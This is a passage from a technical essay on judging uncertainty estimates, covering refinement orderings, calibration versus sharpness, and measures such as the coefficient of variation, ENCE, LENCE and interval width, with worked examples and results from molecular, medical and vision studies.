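All these examples involve particular decisions, but the refinement ordering of DeGroot and Fienberg leads to a general result for forecasts of yes/no events. Let $\nu_1(x)$ be the share of days on which forecaster 1 announces the probability $x$, and $\nu_2(y)$ the same for forecaster 2. Both are calibrated. Forecaster 1 is at least as refined as forecaster 2 if some randomising rule $h(y \mid x)$, which replaces the forecast $x$ by $y$ with a fixed probability, satisfies

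$$\sum_x h(y \mid x)\,\nu_1(x) = \nu_2(y), \qquad \sum_x h(y \mid x)\,x\,\nu_1(x) = y\,\nu_2(y) \quad \text{for all } y$$

The first equation says that the altered forecasts occur as often as forecaster 2's, and the second that they are still calibrated.

The forecaster who always says 30% has a colleague who says 60% on a third of days and 15% on the rest. Replacing each of his forecasts with their average, $0.60 \times \tfrac13 + 0.15 \times \tfrac23 = 0.30$, reproduces hers. His forecasts can't be recovered from hers, because if a random third of hers were changed to 60%, it would rain on only 30% of those days.

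For calibrated forecasters, this ordering is the same as the one the statistician David Blackwell introduced in 1951 to compare experiments. As *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) summarises Blackwell's theorem, one experiment is at least as valuable as another in every decision problem if and only if adding noise to the first can produce the second. In *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, DeGroot (1987) applied this to forecasts and concluded that anyone choosing between two calibrated experts should consult the more refined one, whatever their utility function.

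The expected payoff of any action is a straight line in the probability $p$. A user picks the best action at each $p$, so their expected payoff is the maximum of these lines, which is convex. Its average over spread-out forecasts is therefore never lower than its value at their mean.

For example, suppose a picnic is worth 1 if it stays dry and −2 if it rains, and cancelling is worth 0. With a forecast of 30% every day, the organiser always holds the picnic and gains 0.10 a day on average. With the colleague's forecasts, she cancels when the chance of rain is 60% and gains 0.37 a day. If a rainy picnic were worth −0.1 instead of −2, she would hold it every day with either forecaster and gain 0.67, so the colleague's forecasts would gain her nothing extra.

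*Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) quantifies the ordering as the largest advantage that one forecaster can offer over another across all decisions where rain changes the payoff of each action by at most 1. For these two forecasters, that advantage is 0.2. A gambler who can bet for or against rain at odds that correspond to 30% would gain 0.2 per day from the colleague's forecasts and nothing from the constant forecast.

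The theorem has several conditions:

- Both forecasters must be calibrated. Feng and colleagues describe a slightly miscalibrated forecaster who is more useful in every decision than one who always says 50%, because her forecasts are nearly always 0% or 100% and correct. But miscalibration can also make informative forecasts harmful. If it rains on 1% of the days with a forecast of 0%, someone who skips a precaution on those days to save 1, and loses 1,000 if it rains, is worse off by 9 a day on average.
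- The user must choose one forecaster, at equal cost. If she can hear both, the less refined one may still add something. DeGroot gives an example of two calibrated experts who only ever say 25% or 75%, but whose forecasts together reveal the outcome with certainty. This could happen if, for instance, it rained exactly when they disagreed.
- The two forecasters must be comparable, and many pairs are not. Suppose a third forecaster says 0% on a tenth of days and 33% on the rest. A farmer who dries hay only when the risk of rain is below 5% would prefer him to the colleague, but the picnic organiser would not.

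A constant forecast, being the least refined, can always be compared with any other calibrated one.

The ordering also extends beyond yes/no events. In *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008), one forecast is sufficient for another if averaging the outcome distributions behind the first gives the distribution behind the second. B is sufficient in this sense for the recalibrated version of A, whose error distribution is an equal mixture of B's two. A user who ignores B's standard deviation is left with that version of A, so no user who acts on the stated distributions can do better with A than with B.

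### When a constant is enough

Some users need only the total or average error. Over 1,000 cases with independent errors, half of them easy, both estimators give a variance of 5,000 for the summed error, or a standard deviation of about 71. A constant is therefore good enough for an overall error budget or for setting one price that covers the average risk.

But this holds only while the mix of cases stays the same. If the share of hard cases rises to 80%, the mean squared error becomes $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 9 = 7.4$. B's mean stated variance also rises to 7.4, while A's stays at 5. A's uncertainty for the total of a subset can be wrong for the same reason. For the sum of 100 easy cases, A gives a standard deviation of about 22, when the correct value is 10.

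A constant is also correct where the noise really is constant, and a simple rule may be enough where conditions hardly change. In *CalibTrack*, Roberts, Iyer and Ayanian (2026) trained a network to predict the uncertainty of each detection when several cameras track pedestrians. They compared it with a hand-tuned rule whose uncertainty varies mainly with estimated distance. With one tracking algorithm, the rule scored 95.5 out of 100 for keeping track of people's identities in clean images, and the network scored 89.6. Averaged over six simulated conditions, such as bad weather and camera noise, the network was slightly ahead, at 77.6 against 75.8.

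## Which measures of spread can be reported beside calibration?

A calibration score doesn't show whether an estimator's uncertainty is constant, so many researchers report a measure of spread beside it. These measures use only the stated uncertainties, not the outcomes. Some give the average size of the uncertainty, and others show how much it varies from input to input.

The average of the predicted variances and the variance of the $\sigma$ values are easy to confuse, and a phrase like "the overall variance of the uncertainty" could mean either. The average measures how uncertain the model is overall, while the variance of the $\sigma$ values shows whether it is more uncertain about some inputs than about others. Estimator A, which states a standard deviation of 2.24 for every input, has an average predicted variance of 5, and its $\sigma$ values have a variance of 0. Estimator B, which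 states 1 for easy inputs and 3 for hard ones, has the same average predicted variance, but its $\sigma$ values have a variance of 1. Both quantities are in squared units of the target, so readers can't tell from the units which one a paper reports.

### Formulas and units

The mean predicted variance, which Kuleshov and colleagues proposed as a measure of sharpness, is

$$\text{mean variance} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sigma_t^2$$

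For the courier's model, the mean variance is in minutes squared. Dai, Adhikari and Wen (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation in Atomistic Machine Learning*, take the square root, as Tran and colleagues did in 2020. The result, the root mean variance over the whole test set, has the same units as the target, so it is directly comparable with the RMSE.

The mean prediction interval width (MPIW) is also in the target's units. For intervals that run from $l_t$ to $u_t$ and have a stated probability $p$, it is

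$$\text{MPIW}(p) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(u_t - l_t)$$

For Gaussian forecasts, the mean interval width at a probability of 68.26% is twice the mean $\sigma$, as Harris, Bench and colleagues (2026) point out in *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models*. At 90% it is 3.29 times the mean $\sigma$. The mean width and the mean $\sigma$ therefore contain the same information for Gaussian forecasts.

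Gneiting and colleagues called their box plots of interval widths a sharpness diagram. In such a plot, the widths of A's 90% intervals would appear as a flat line at 7.36, while B's would range from 3.29 to 9.87. The diagram shows both how wide the intervals are and how much their widths vary, but it doesn't fit into a table of results.

The coefficient of variation, which Levi and colleagues introduced for this purpose, reduces the variation to one number:

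$$C_v = \frac{1}{\bar\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\sigma_t-\bar\sigma)^2}, \qquad \bar\sigma = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sigma_t$$

$C_v$ has no units, so converting the courier's predictions from minutes to seconds leaves it unchanged, while the mean width grows by a factor of 60. In *Calibrated Uncertainty for Molecular Property Prediction*, Busk, Jørgensen and colleagues (2021) divide by the number of cases instead of $T-1$. The difference matters only for tiny samples. With one easy and one hard case, B's $C_v$ would be 0.71 when dividing by $T-1$ and 0.50 when dividing by the number of cases, but with thousands of cases both give 0.50. The choice between standard deviations and variances matters more. B's variances are 1 and 9, and their coefficient of variation is 0.80, compared with 0.50 for the standard deviations.

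The table gives all these measures for A, B and the recalibrated version of A, which replaces the Gaussian with the pooled distribution of the errors.

| Measure | A | A, recalibrated | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean variance | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Root mean variance | 2.24 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Mean $\sigma$ | 2.24 | 2.24 | 2.00 |
| Mean width of 68% intervals | 4.47 | 3.53 | 4.00 |
| Mean width of 90% intervals | 7.36 | 7.70 | 6.58 |
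| Variance of $\sigma$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $C_v$ | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

### Calibration fixes the mean variance

The tie in the first two rows follows from variance calibration. If we average its condition over all the values of $\sigma$ that the model states, we get

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\mu(x))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\mu(x))^2 \,\big|\, \sigma(x)\big]\Big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(x)^2\big]$$

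The first step holds for any data, because the overall average equals the average of the group averages, weighted by group size. The second step uses the calibration condition that squared errors average $\sigma^2$ at each stated $\sigma$. The left-hand side is the mean squared error, which depends only on the point predictions. Every variance-calibrated estimator with the same point predictions therefore has the same mean variance, however well it separates easy cases from hard ones.

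If we measure sharpness this way, the advice to maximise sharpness subject to calibration rewards only better point predictions. It gives no reason to prefer B to A.

Gneiting and colleagues' theorem about fixed forecasts gives the same result if we treat the errors as the outcomes to forecast. The recalibrated version of A issues one fixed distribution for all errors. Its point predictions are correct, so the true error distributions all have a mean of zero. In that case, the theorem implies that the variance of the fixed distribution equals the average true variance, $(1+9)/2 = 5$.

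The root mean variance, a measure of sharpness, can tell a reader who already knows the RMSE almost nothing new. Busk and colleagues trained ensembles of five neural networks to predict the energies of molecules and then recalibrated the stated variances. In two experiments, they trained on one dataset and tested on another. In one, the RMSE was 0.741 electronvolts (eV) and the root mean variance was 0.744 eV. In the other, the RMSE was 0.174 eV and the root mean variance was 0.178 eV.

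In their other three experiments, which used random splits of a single dataset, the root mean variance was below the RMSE. The gap was largest on the PC9 dataset, where the root mean variance was 0.061 eV and the RMSE was 0.084 eV, so the mean stated variance was only about half the mean squared error. Yet the ENCE was just 6.5%, probably because it gives every bin the same weight, while a few molecules with very large errors can account for much of the mean squared error. The low root mean variance is a sign of overconfidence, although it looks like good sharpness.

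The same comparison changes how to read an older result from materials science. According to Dai and colleagues, Tran and colleagues trained several models to predict how strongly small molecules bind to metal surfaces. All the models had a mean absolute error of about 0.20 eV and similar scores on a test of quantile calibration. Sharpness (root mean variance) was 0.14 eV for an ensemble of networks and 0.09 eV for Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network many times with random parts switched off. Dai and colleagues call the dropout model much sharper.

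But an RMSE is never smaller than the mean absolute error, so a variance-calibrated model with these errors must have a root mean variance of at least 0.20 eV. Both models were below that, and the "sharper" one was further below. $C_v$ was 0.82 for dropout and 1.06 for the ensemble, so neither model's uncertainty estimates were close to constant.

### How the mean width and the coefficient of variation differ

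The variance of the $\sigma$ values is their mean square minus the square of their mean. Rearranged, this gives

$$\text{mean variance} = \bar\sigma^2 + \text{variance of } \sigma = \bar\sigma^2\,(1 + C_v^2)$$

if we divide by the number of cases when calculating $C_v$. Calibration fixes the left-hand side at the mean squared error, so

$$\bar\sigma = \frac{\text{RMSE}}{\sqrt{1+C_v^2}}$$

For A this is $2.24/1 = 2.24$, and for B it is $2.24/\sqrt{1.25} = 2$. The courier's two models have the same mean variance of 25, which splits into $25 + 0$ for the constant model and $16 + 9$ for the other, which has a $C_v$ of 0.75.

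Therefore, among variance-calibrated estimators with the same point predictions, one with a higher $C_v$ always has a lower mean $\sigma$. In the running example, B's mean of 2 is the lowest any such estimator can have. An estimator that groups easy and hard cases together must give them all a $\sigma$ equal to the square root of their average variance, which is larger than the average of their correct standard deviations.

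Suppose an estimator correctly classifies 80% of the easy cases and 80% of the hard ones. To be calibrated, it must assign a $\sigma$ of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 9} = 1.61$ to the cases it classifies as easy and $\sqrt{0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 9} = 2.72$ to those it classifies as hard. Its mean $\sigma$ is 2.17 and its $C_v$ is 0.26, so it falls between A and B on both measures.

This link between $C_v$ and skill depends on variance calibration, because adding noise to the error bars can also raise $C_v$. In one of Levi and colleagues' simulations, the true standard deviations were spread evenly between 0.1 and 1, and the network's stated ones were random numbers between 1 and 10. By our calculation, both sets have a $C_v$ of 0.47. Levi and colleagues therefore recommend the ENCE as the main measure and $C_v$ as a secondary one.

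The mean $\sigma$ is much less sensitive than $C_v$ to variation in the uncertainty estimates. It is only 0.5% lower than for a constant estimate when $C_v$ is 0.1, 11% lower when $C_v$ is 0.5, and 29% lower when $C_v$ is 1. With B, a user can cut the mean squared error by 80% by keeping the safest half of the cases, but B's 90% intervals are on average only 11% narrower than A's.

Slight overconfidence can hide a difference of that size. If A stated a standard deviation of 2 instead of 2.24, its intervals would be as narrow as B's on average, and its 90% intervals would still cover 86% of outcomes, down from 89%. Widths are therefore hard to compare unless the estimators have nearly the same coverage.

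The constant estimator can have the smaller mean width even when coverage is exactly right. The 68% intervals of the recalibrated A have a width of 3.53, which is narrower than B's average of 4.00, although both cover 68% of all outcomes. The recalibrated A uses an interval of ±1.76 everywhere, which contains 92% of the easy cases and 44% of the hard ones. Easy cases need little width, so A can reach 68% overall with a narrower interval by covering nearly all of them. B covers 68% of each group, which requires an interval of ±3 for the hard cases.

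In this example, B's intervals are narrower on average only above a level of about 80%. A different mix of noise levels would change that threshold.

Harris and colleagues recommend reporting the mean width together with coverage, with the goal of coverage close to the stated probability and a mean width close to zero. At the 68% level, which they use as their example, the recalibrated A would beat B by that standard, although the checks they also recommend within subsets of the data could reveal the problem. $C_v$ doesn't depend on a choice of level, and it is zero for both versions of A.

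### Rescaling improves calibration but not the coefficient of variation

Levi and colleagues' experiment with road scenes shows why the two numbers should be reported together. They used a network that draws a box around each car, person or other object in a photograph. The box has four coordinates, and the network outputs a separate $\sigma$ for each. They trained the network on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, then recalibrated it on about 6,000 images from the KITTI driving dataset. They tested it on about 1,500 other KITTI images containing 37,000 objects.

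At first the network was overconfident, because its actual errors were larger than the stated ones in every bin. To correct this, Levi and colleagues multiplied all the $\sigma$ values for a coordinate by one factor $s$. They chose the factor that gave the recalibration data the highest likelihood, and this factor was between 1.1 and 1.2 for each coordinate. They also tried the quantile recalibration of Kuleshov and colleagues.

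| Box coordinate | ENCE before | ENCE after scaling | ENCE after quantile recalibration | $C_v$ (all three) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 16.5% | 8.3% | 6.0% | 0.40 |
| Vertical position | 25.4% | 4.7% | 3.9% | 0.33 |
| Width | 24.4% | 8.4% | 12.6% | 0.38 |
| Height | 12.6% | 5.7% | 11.2% | 0.26 |

Scaling roughly halved the calibration error for the horizontal position and cut it by more than four fifths for the vertical position. But $C_v$ stayed exactly the same, because multiplying every $\sigma$ by $s$ multiplies both their standard deviation and their mean by $s$:

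$$C_v(s\sigma) = \frac{s \times \text{standard deviation of } \sigma}{s \times \text{mean of } \sigma} = C_v(\sigma)$$

The network became better at stating how large its errors were overall, but no better at telling which boxes were less reliable.

Scaling by a factor of 1.1 to 1.2 widens every interval by 10% to 20% and raises the mean variance by 21% to 44%. By the average measures of sharpness, the corrected network is therefore less sharp than the overconfident one, although both rank the boxes in the same order.

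Before scaling, the network's actual error in horizontal position was on average 1.165 times the stated error. Multiplying the stated errors by a factor between 1.1 and 1.2 brings this average ratio close to 1, yet the scaled network still had a calibration error (ENCE) of 8.3%. The stated errors must therefore have been too large in some bins and too small in others, which a single factor can't correct.

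A method that scales different $\sigma$ values by different factors can fix such errors, but it can also change $C_v$. Busk and colleagues applied isotonic regression to the variances, so each molecule had its own scaling factor. In one experiment these factors had a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.53. A $C_v$ calculated before this kind of recalibration doesn't describe the uncertainties that users will receive, so it has to be recalculated afterwards.

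### Use in chemistry, materials science and medicine

Chemists were early to report ENCE and $C_v$ together, partly because a method might lower its calibration error merely by making its uncertainties more alike. To check for this, *Evaluating Scalable Uncertainty Estimation Methods for DNN-Based Molecular Property Prediction* compared both numbers for several methods on about 130,000 molecules from the QM9 dataset. The methods included ordinary ensembling, which trains the same network several times from different starting points, and bootstrapping, which also gives each network a different random sample of the training data.

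| Test molecules | Method | ENCE | $C_v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Ensembling | 34.0 | 0.67 |
| Random sample | Bootstrapping | 24.8 | 0.71 |
| Unfamiliar structures | Ensembling | 61.2 | 0.65 |
| Unfamiliar structures | Bootstrapping | 50.9 | 0.79 |

The ENCE values are apparently percentages. Bootstrapping had the lower calibration error on both test sets, and its uncertainties varied more, so reduced variation does not explain its advantage. The comparison is fair because both methods were tested on the same molecules. A $C_v$ from a different dataset would be a poor basis for comparison, since the true noise may vary more in one dataset than in another.

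As Busk and colleagues trained on more QM9 molecules, $C_v$ rose clearly but the ENCE hardly changed. The uncertainties had agreed well with the errors on average from the start, and the additional data improved them by making them depend more on the molecule.

Across their five experiments, calibration and variation even pointed in opposite directions:

| Training data → test data | ENCE | $C_v$ |
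|---|---|---|
| QM9 → QM9 (first energy measure) | 4.8% | 1.89 |
| QM9 → QM9 (second energy measure) | 7.2% | 1.73 |
| PC9 → PC9 | 6.5% | 2.20 |
| QM9 → PC9 | 2.2% | 0.63 |
| PC9 → QM9 | 3.1% | 0.56 |

The two experiments with a change of dataset had the lowest calibration errors and also the lowest $C_v$ values. Their uncertainties were less useful for sorting predictions, although someone who looked only at the ENCE would have considered them the best of the five. Leaving out the most uncertain fifth of the molecules almost halved the mean absolute error when the networks trained and tested on PC9, but the error fell less steeply when they trained on PC9 and tested on QM9.

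The low ENCE values in these two experiments may be partly due to the size of their test sets, as well as the lack of variation. Their test sets had about 78,000 and 112,000 molecules, while the others had between 9,000 and 14,000, and Pernot showed that chance alone raises the ENCE when bins contain fewer cases.

Medical researchers have not settled on a measure of spread. The 2026 guide by Harris and colleagues covers photoplethysmography, in which a device such as a smartwatch shines light into the skin to follow the pulse. Its measures for regression include the mean interval width but not $C_v$. The width is easier for a doctor to interpret, since an interval 30 mmHg wide around a blood pressure reading has a more obvious clinical meaning than a $C_v$ of 0.4.

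Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods on such signals in *A Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification Techniques in Deep Learning*. Their main results for blood pressure include coverage, the ENCE and the continuous ranked probability score, but neither interval widths nor $C_v$, which makes one of their findings hard to interpret. For a single network that predicts a mean and a variance, the ENCE for systolic pressure was 10.2% on patients who also appeared in the training data but only 4.6% on new patients, even though the mean absolute error rose from 10.5 to 12.4 mmHg.

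The network's uncertainties may have matched its errors better on the new patients, or they may have become more similar to one another, as in the transfer experiments with molecules. A $C_v$ for each test set would help to distinguish these explanations. Bench and colleagues plotted individual errors against estimated uncertainties for two other methods, and concluded that both were unreliable for individual predictions on new patients.

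Some recent studies report how well the stated uncertainty follows the actual error instead of a measure of spread. In *ImmuVis*, Możejko, Gogolewski and colleagues (2026) built three versions of a model that predicts missing protein measurements in images of tissue. All three had a calibration error of 0.029, but the correlation between stated uncertainty and actual error ranged from 0.922 to 0.941. A second measure compares how pixels are sorted by stated uncertainty with how they are sorted by actual error. Lower is better, and the three versions scored 0.0112, 0.0132 and 0.0135. Both measures require the outcomes, unlike $C_v$ or the mean width.

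## When does a measure of spread mislead?

Neither the coefficient of variation ($C_v$) nor the mean interval width depends on the outcomes, so a bad estimator can have a good value of either. Suppose estimator C makes the same correct point predictions as A and B, but tosses a coin for each case and states a standard deviation of 1 for heads and 3 for tails. B also states 1 and 3 equally often, so C has the same mean variance (5), $C_v$ (0.50) and average 90% interval width (6.58). But half of the cases where C states 1 are hard, whereas B states 1 only for easy cases.

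### Variation can be noise

C is less useful than the constant estimator A. Keeping only the half of the cases with the lowest stated uncertainty doesn't help with either estimator, because the root mean square error stays at 2.24. But A is better for combining pairs of measurements when each is weighted by the inverse of its stated variance. Half the time, C assigns an uncertainty of 1 to one measurement and 3 to the other, so they get weights of 0.9 and 0.1 even though they are equally accurate on average. The error variance of the combined estimate averages 3.3 with C, 2.5 with A and 1.7 with B.

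C initially fails a coverage test, because its 90% intervals contain only 80% of outcomes. The quantile recalibration of Kuleshov and colleagues corrects this by widening the intervals to ±2.62 for heads and ±7.86 for tails. Coverage is then exactly 90%, but the $C_v$ is still 0.50.

The Cauchy forecaster of Levi and colleagues passes the quantile test without any recalibration, although its widths are random. For each outcome $y$ from a standard Gaussian, the forecaster draws an unrelated number $z$ from the same Gaussian and uses $\gamma = |z|$ as the scale of the forecast. The PIT value of the outcome is then

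$$F_t(y) = F\!\left(\frac{y}{|z|}\right), \qquad F(u) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arctan u}{\pi}$$

where $F$ is the cumulative distribution function of a Cauchy distribution with scale 1. The ratio $y/z$ follows exactly this distribution and, by symmetry, so does $y/|z|$. Putting a continuous variable into its own cumulative distribution function always gives values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated at every level.

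The central 90% interval of such a forecast is $\pm 6.31\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is 0.1, the interval contains 47% of outcomes, and if $\gamma$ is 1, it contains nearly all of them. Coverage averages exactly 90% over all values of $\gamma$. The interval widths have a coefficient of variation of 0.76, although the noise in the outcomes never changes. Cauchy distributions are unusual because their tails are too heavy to have a variance. But Levi and colleagues note that a version with Gaussian forecasts also exists, although it has no familiar formula.

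Levi and colleagues also ran an experiment with a neural network, using 50,000 generated samples. For each sample, they drew $x$ evenly between 0.1 and 1, then drew the outcome from a Gaussian whose mean and standard deviation both equal $x$. The network learned to predict the outcome, but they drew each forecast's standard deviation $\sigma$ at random between 1 and 10. They then recalibrated the forecasts on 6,000 separate samples. After quantile recalibration, the expected and observed confidence levels matched almost perfectly, although the stated standard deviations had no relation to the true ones.

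For comparison, the network was also trained to predict $\sigma$, which it learned to do almost perfectly. On the quantile test, the learned and random uncertainties looked almost the same. The $C_v$ doesn't separate them either, because it is about 0.47 for both. Levi and colleagues got a similar result with their road-scene detector when they left the part of the network that outputs $\sigma$ untrained.

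Uncertainty estimates from a widely used method can also vary a lot without being very informative. In *Evaluating Scalable Uncertainty Estimation Methods for DNN-Based Molecular Property Prediction*, Scalia and colleagues estimated epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the right model, by measuring how much several predictions for the same molecule disagreed. The last column below shows the mean absolute error on all molecules divided by the error on the roughly 1% with the most confident predictions, so higher is better.

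| Method | $C_v$ | ENCE | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.97 | 4001.6 | 1.67 |
| Ensembling | 0.74 | 64.7 | 6.72 |
| Bootstrapping | 0.74 | 30.5 | 6.85 |

The uncertainties from dropout varied the most, but they were by far the worst calibrated and the least useful for finding reliable predictions. On molecules with unfamiliar structures, their $C_v$ rose to 1.63, but the error ratio was still only 1.64.

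One way to detect pure noise is to compare the mean variance with the mean squared error after quantile recalibration. For Gaussian forecasts like C's, this recalibration brings the mean squared z-score to 1. If $\sigma$ is unrelated to the error $\varepsilon$, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon^2]\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\right] = 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2] \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[1/\sigma^2]} = \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon^2]$$

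with equality only if $\sigma$ is constant. Random uncertainty is therefore too large on average. Recalibration raises C's mean variance from 5 to 13.9, while its mean squared error stays at 5. In the experiment with the random $\sigma$ values, the two numbers would be about 1.37 and 0.37. But this check is weak when the noise is slight. Random variation with a $C_v$ of 0.1 raises the mean variance by only about 4%, which is less than the typical chance variation in the mean squared error of 1,000 cases.

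A better remedy is to calibrate each level of stated uncertainty separately before calculating the $C_v$. C's actual error is 2.24 whether its stated uncertainty is 1 or 3, so this calibration replaces both values with 2.24. C's $C_v$ then falls to zero, while B's stays at 0.50.

Meteorologists used the coefficient of variation before machine learning researchers did. Jewson and colleagues introduced it in 2003 for ensemble weather forecasts, which are made by running a weather model several times from slightly different starting conditions and using the spread of the results as a guide to uncertainty. *Probabilistic forecasts of temperature* stresses that the coefficient can only be calculated after calibration.

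### Constant uncertainty can be correct

A high $C_v$ is desirable only if the noise varies, although Levi and colleagues wrote that it should ideally be high. Suppose the noise in the running example had a standard deviation of 2.24 for every input. A would then be exactly right, and B would be as misleading as C. B's 90% intervals would contain 54% of outcomes in half of the cases and 97% in the other half. The error variance of combined pairs would be 3.3 with B's weights and 2.5 with A's. But the $C_v$ would still be 0 for A and 0.50 for B.

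Landsgesell and colleagues call this kind of variation "spurious confidence variation" and consider dispersion meaningful only for data with varying noise. Users often don't know whether the noise in their data varies, and they can't find out from the $C_v$.

Even when the noise varies, a higher $C_v$ can be worse. If the point predictions are correct, the best $C_v$ is that of the true standard deviations, which is 0.50 in the running example. An exaggerated version of B might give standard deviations of 0.5 for easy cases and 3.12 for hard ones. Its mean variance would still be 5, and it would sort the cases as well as B does. Its $C_v$ would be higher, at 0.72, but its 90% intervals would contain only 59% of the easy cases.

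No single value of the coefficient of variation, $C_v$, can be a target for all datasets. Scalia and colleagues give three reasons not to treat it as an absolute measure of quality: more varied uncertainty estimates aren't necessarily more accurate, the true uncertainties may vary little in a homogeneous dataset, and dividing by the mean removes all information about how large the uncertainties are.

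*Scalable Uncertainty Quantification for Extreme Weather Forecasting via Empirical Neural Tangent Kernels* (2026) nevertheless suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a $C_v$ above 0.3 indicates substantial variation between forecasts and one below 0.1 indicates nearly uniform intervals. These thresholds are reasonable descriptions of the intervals, but they don't measure quality, because C has a $C_v$ above 0.3 and a correct constant estimate has one below 0.1. The paper adds that the $C_v$ doesn't show whether uncertainty is higher for the difficult forecasts, and checks this separately with a rank correlation.

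A low $C_v$ may even be a reason to choose a simpler model. According to *Probabilistic forecasts of temperature*, if the calibrated uncertainty varies little relative to its mean, it may be reasonable to treat the uncertainty as constant.

### A calibrated forecaster can be sharper than the ideal one

Measures of average width can mislead for a different reason. The advice to maximise sharpness subject to calibration assumes that no calibrated forecaster can be sharper than an ideal one, who knows the true distribution of every outcome. Gneiting and colleagues, who gave this advice, also showed that a forecaster can be quantile calibrated and still be sharper than the ideal one.

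Their counterexample has two cases. The first outcome has distribution $G_1$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the second has distribution $G_2$ with standard deviation $\lambda\sigma$. Both are symmetric about zero. For some $a > 1$ and $\lambda < 1/a$, the forecaster issues

$$F_1(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[G_1(x) + G_2\!\left(\tfrac{x}{a}\right)\right], \qquad F_2(x) = F_1(ax)$$

Let $\sigma = 1$, $a = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.25$, and let both true distributions be Gaussian. The first forecast is then an equal mixture of Gaussians with standard deviations 1 and 0.5, so its variance is $(1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625$. The second forecast has the same shape at half the width, so its variance is $0.625/4 = 0.156$. The forecaster's two variances add up to 0.78, while the ideal forecaster's add up to $1 + 0.0625 = 1.06$.

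Yet the forecaster passes the quantile test exactly. If $q$ is the $p$-quantile of the first forecast, the $p$-quantile of the second is $q/2$. The outcomes fall below these values with probabilities $G_1(q)$ and $G_2(q/2)$, which average to $F_1(q) = p$.

The 90% intervals are ±1.31 in the noisy case and ±0.65 in the quiet one, and they contain 81% and 99% of the outcomes, respectively. These coverage errors cancel, as they do for A, but this forecaster also gains sharpness because it removes more variance from the noisy case than it adds to the quiet one.

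(The published text gives the variance of $G_2$ as $\lambda\sigma^2$, but the inequality that follows it requires $\lambda^2\sigma^2$. With these numbers, the printed version would produce a tie at 1.25.)

*Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (Machete, 2011) collects further examples, including one that Pal published in 2010. In Pal's example, the first outcome is the longer of two exponential waiting times and the second is the shorter of another two, but the forecaster treats each outcome as a single waiting time. If each wait averages 1 minute in the first pair and half a minute in the second, the forecaster's variances add up to 1.25 and the ideal forecaster's to 1.31.

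In another of Machete's examples, which forecaster is sharper depends on the measure of sharpness. There are two outcomes, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. One forecast puts half its probability on the lowest third of the range, and the other puts half on the highest third. Together they pass the quantile test. Each has a variance of 0.0856, slightly above the ideal forecaster's 0.0833, which makes them less sharp by that measure. But they are sharper when judged by entropy, which measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability, because theirs is −0.06 and the ideal forecaster's is 0. Machete recommends using entropy to measure sharpness.

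The best defence of the advice is to require a stronger form of calibration. As Pohle recounts, Tsyplakov proved in 2011 that the advice is correct for auto-calibrated forecasts, where the outcomes of all cases with the same forecast follow that forecast. An auto-calibrated forecaster's expected score under a proper scoring rule depends only on how concentrated the forecasts are, so the sharper of two such forecasters always has the better score. The forecaster in the counterexample isn't auto-calibrated, because it states a variance of 0.625 where the true variance is 1. (Pal had tried to prove the principle for weaker forms of calibration in 2009, but the proof was wrong.)

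Real forecasts are rarely auto-calibrated, and improving one can make it less sharp. In an example of Pohle's, each outcome has its own mean and a variance of 1. A forecaster sees the mean with a measurement error of variance 0.5, but ignores this error and states a variance of 1. The mean squared error is 1.5. Recalibration moves the predicted means closer to the long-run average, which lowers the mean squared error to 1.33, and raises the stated variance to the same value.

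Researchers often require much less than auto-calibration. *Scalable Uncertainty Quantification for Extreme Weather Forecasting via Empirical Neural Tangent Kernels* makes mean width the main target and coverage a hard constraint. Correct coverage at one level is an even weaker condition than quantile calibration, so the method that meets it with the narrowest intervals is not necessarily the best forecaster.

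### Combining calibration and spread in one number

Lakara, Seth and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data*, considered it too complex to compare models on two separate measures, so they combined the ENCE and the $C_v$ in a "logarithmic ENCE":

$$\text{LENCE} = \log\left|\,\text{ENCE} + \frac{1}{C_v}\,\right|$$

A lower LENCE is better. A constant estimator has a $C_v$ of zero, so its LENCE is infinite even if its ENCE is zero, as Lakara and colleagues intended. They tested the measure on models that predict temperature, comparing a single model made of decision trees with an ensemble of ten such models.

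| Model | ENCE | $C_v$ | $1/C_v$ | LENCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 1.084 | 0.387 | 2.58 | 1.297 |
| Single model | 3.551 | 0.550 | 1.82 | 1.680 |

The ensemble was judged better than the single model because its LENCE was lower. It was much better calibrated, but its uncertainties also varied less, which LENCE doesn't show because it combines calibration and spread into one number. The term $1/C_v$ makes up 70% of the sum inside the logarithm for the ensemble but only 34% for the single model, so LENCE mostly reflects spread for the ensemble and calibration for the single model.

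These ENCE values are unusually large. For the road-scene detector of Levi and colleagues, $1/C_v$ would make up more than 90% of the sum for every box coordinate. Rescaling cut the detector's ENCE for vertical position from 25.4% to 4.7%, but its LENCE would fall only from 1.19 to 1.12.

The balance also depends on whether the ENCE is written as a fraction or a percentage, and published tables use both. If we enter 25.4 and 4.7 instead of 0.254 and 0.047, the LENCE is 3.35 and 2.05 respectively, and calibration dominates the first value.

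The running example shows how badly the formula can rank estimators. The ENCE values below are for a very large dataset in random order.

| Estimator | ENCE | $C_v$ | LENCE |
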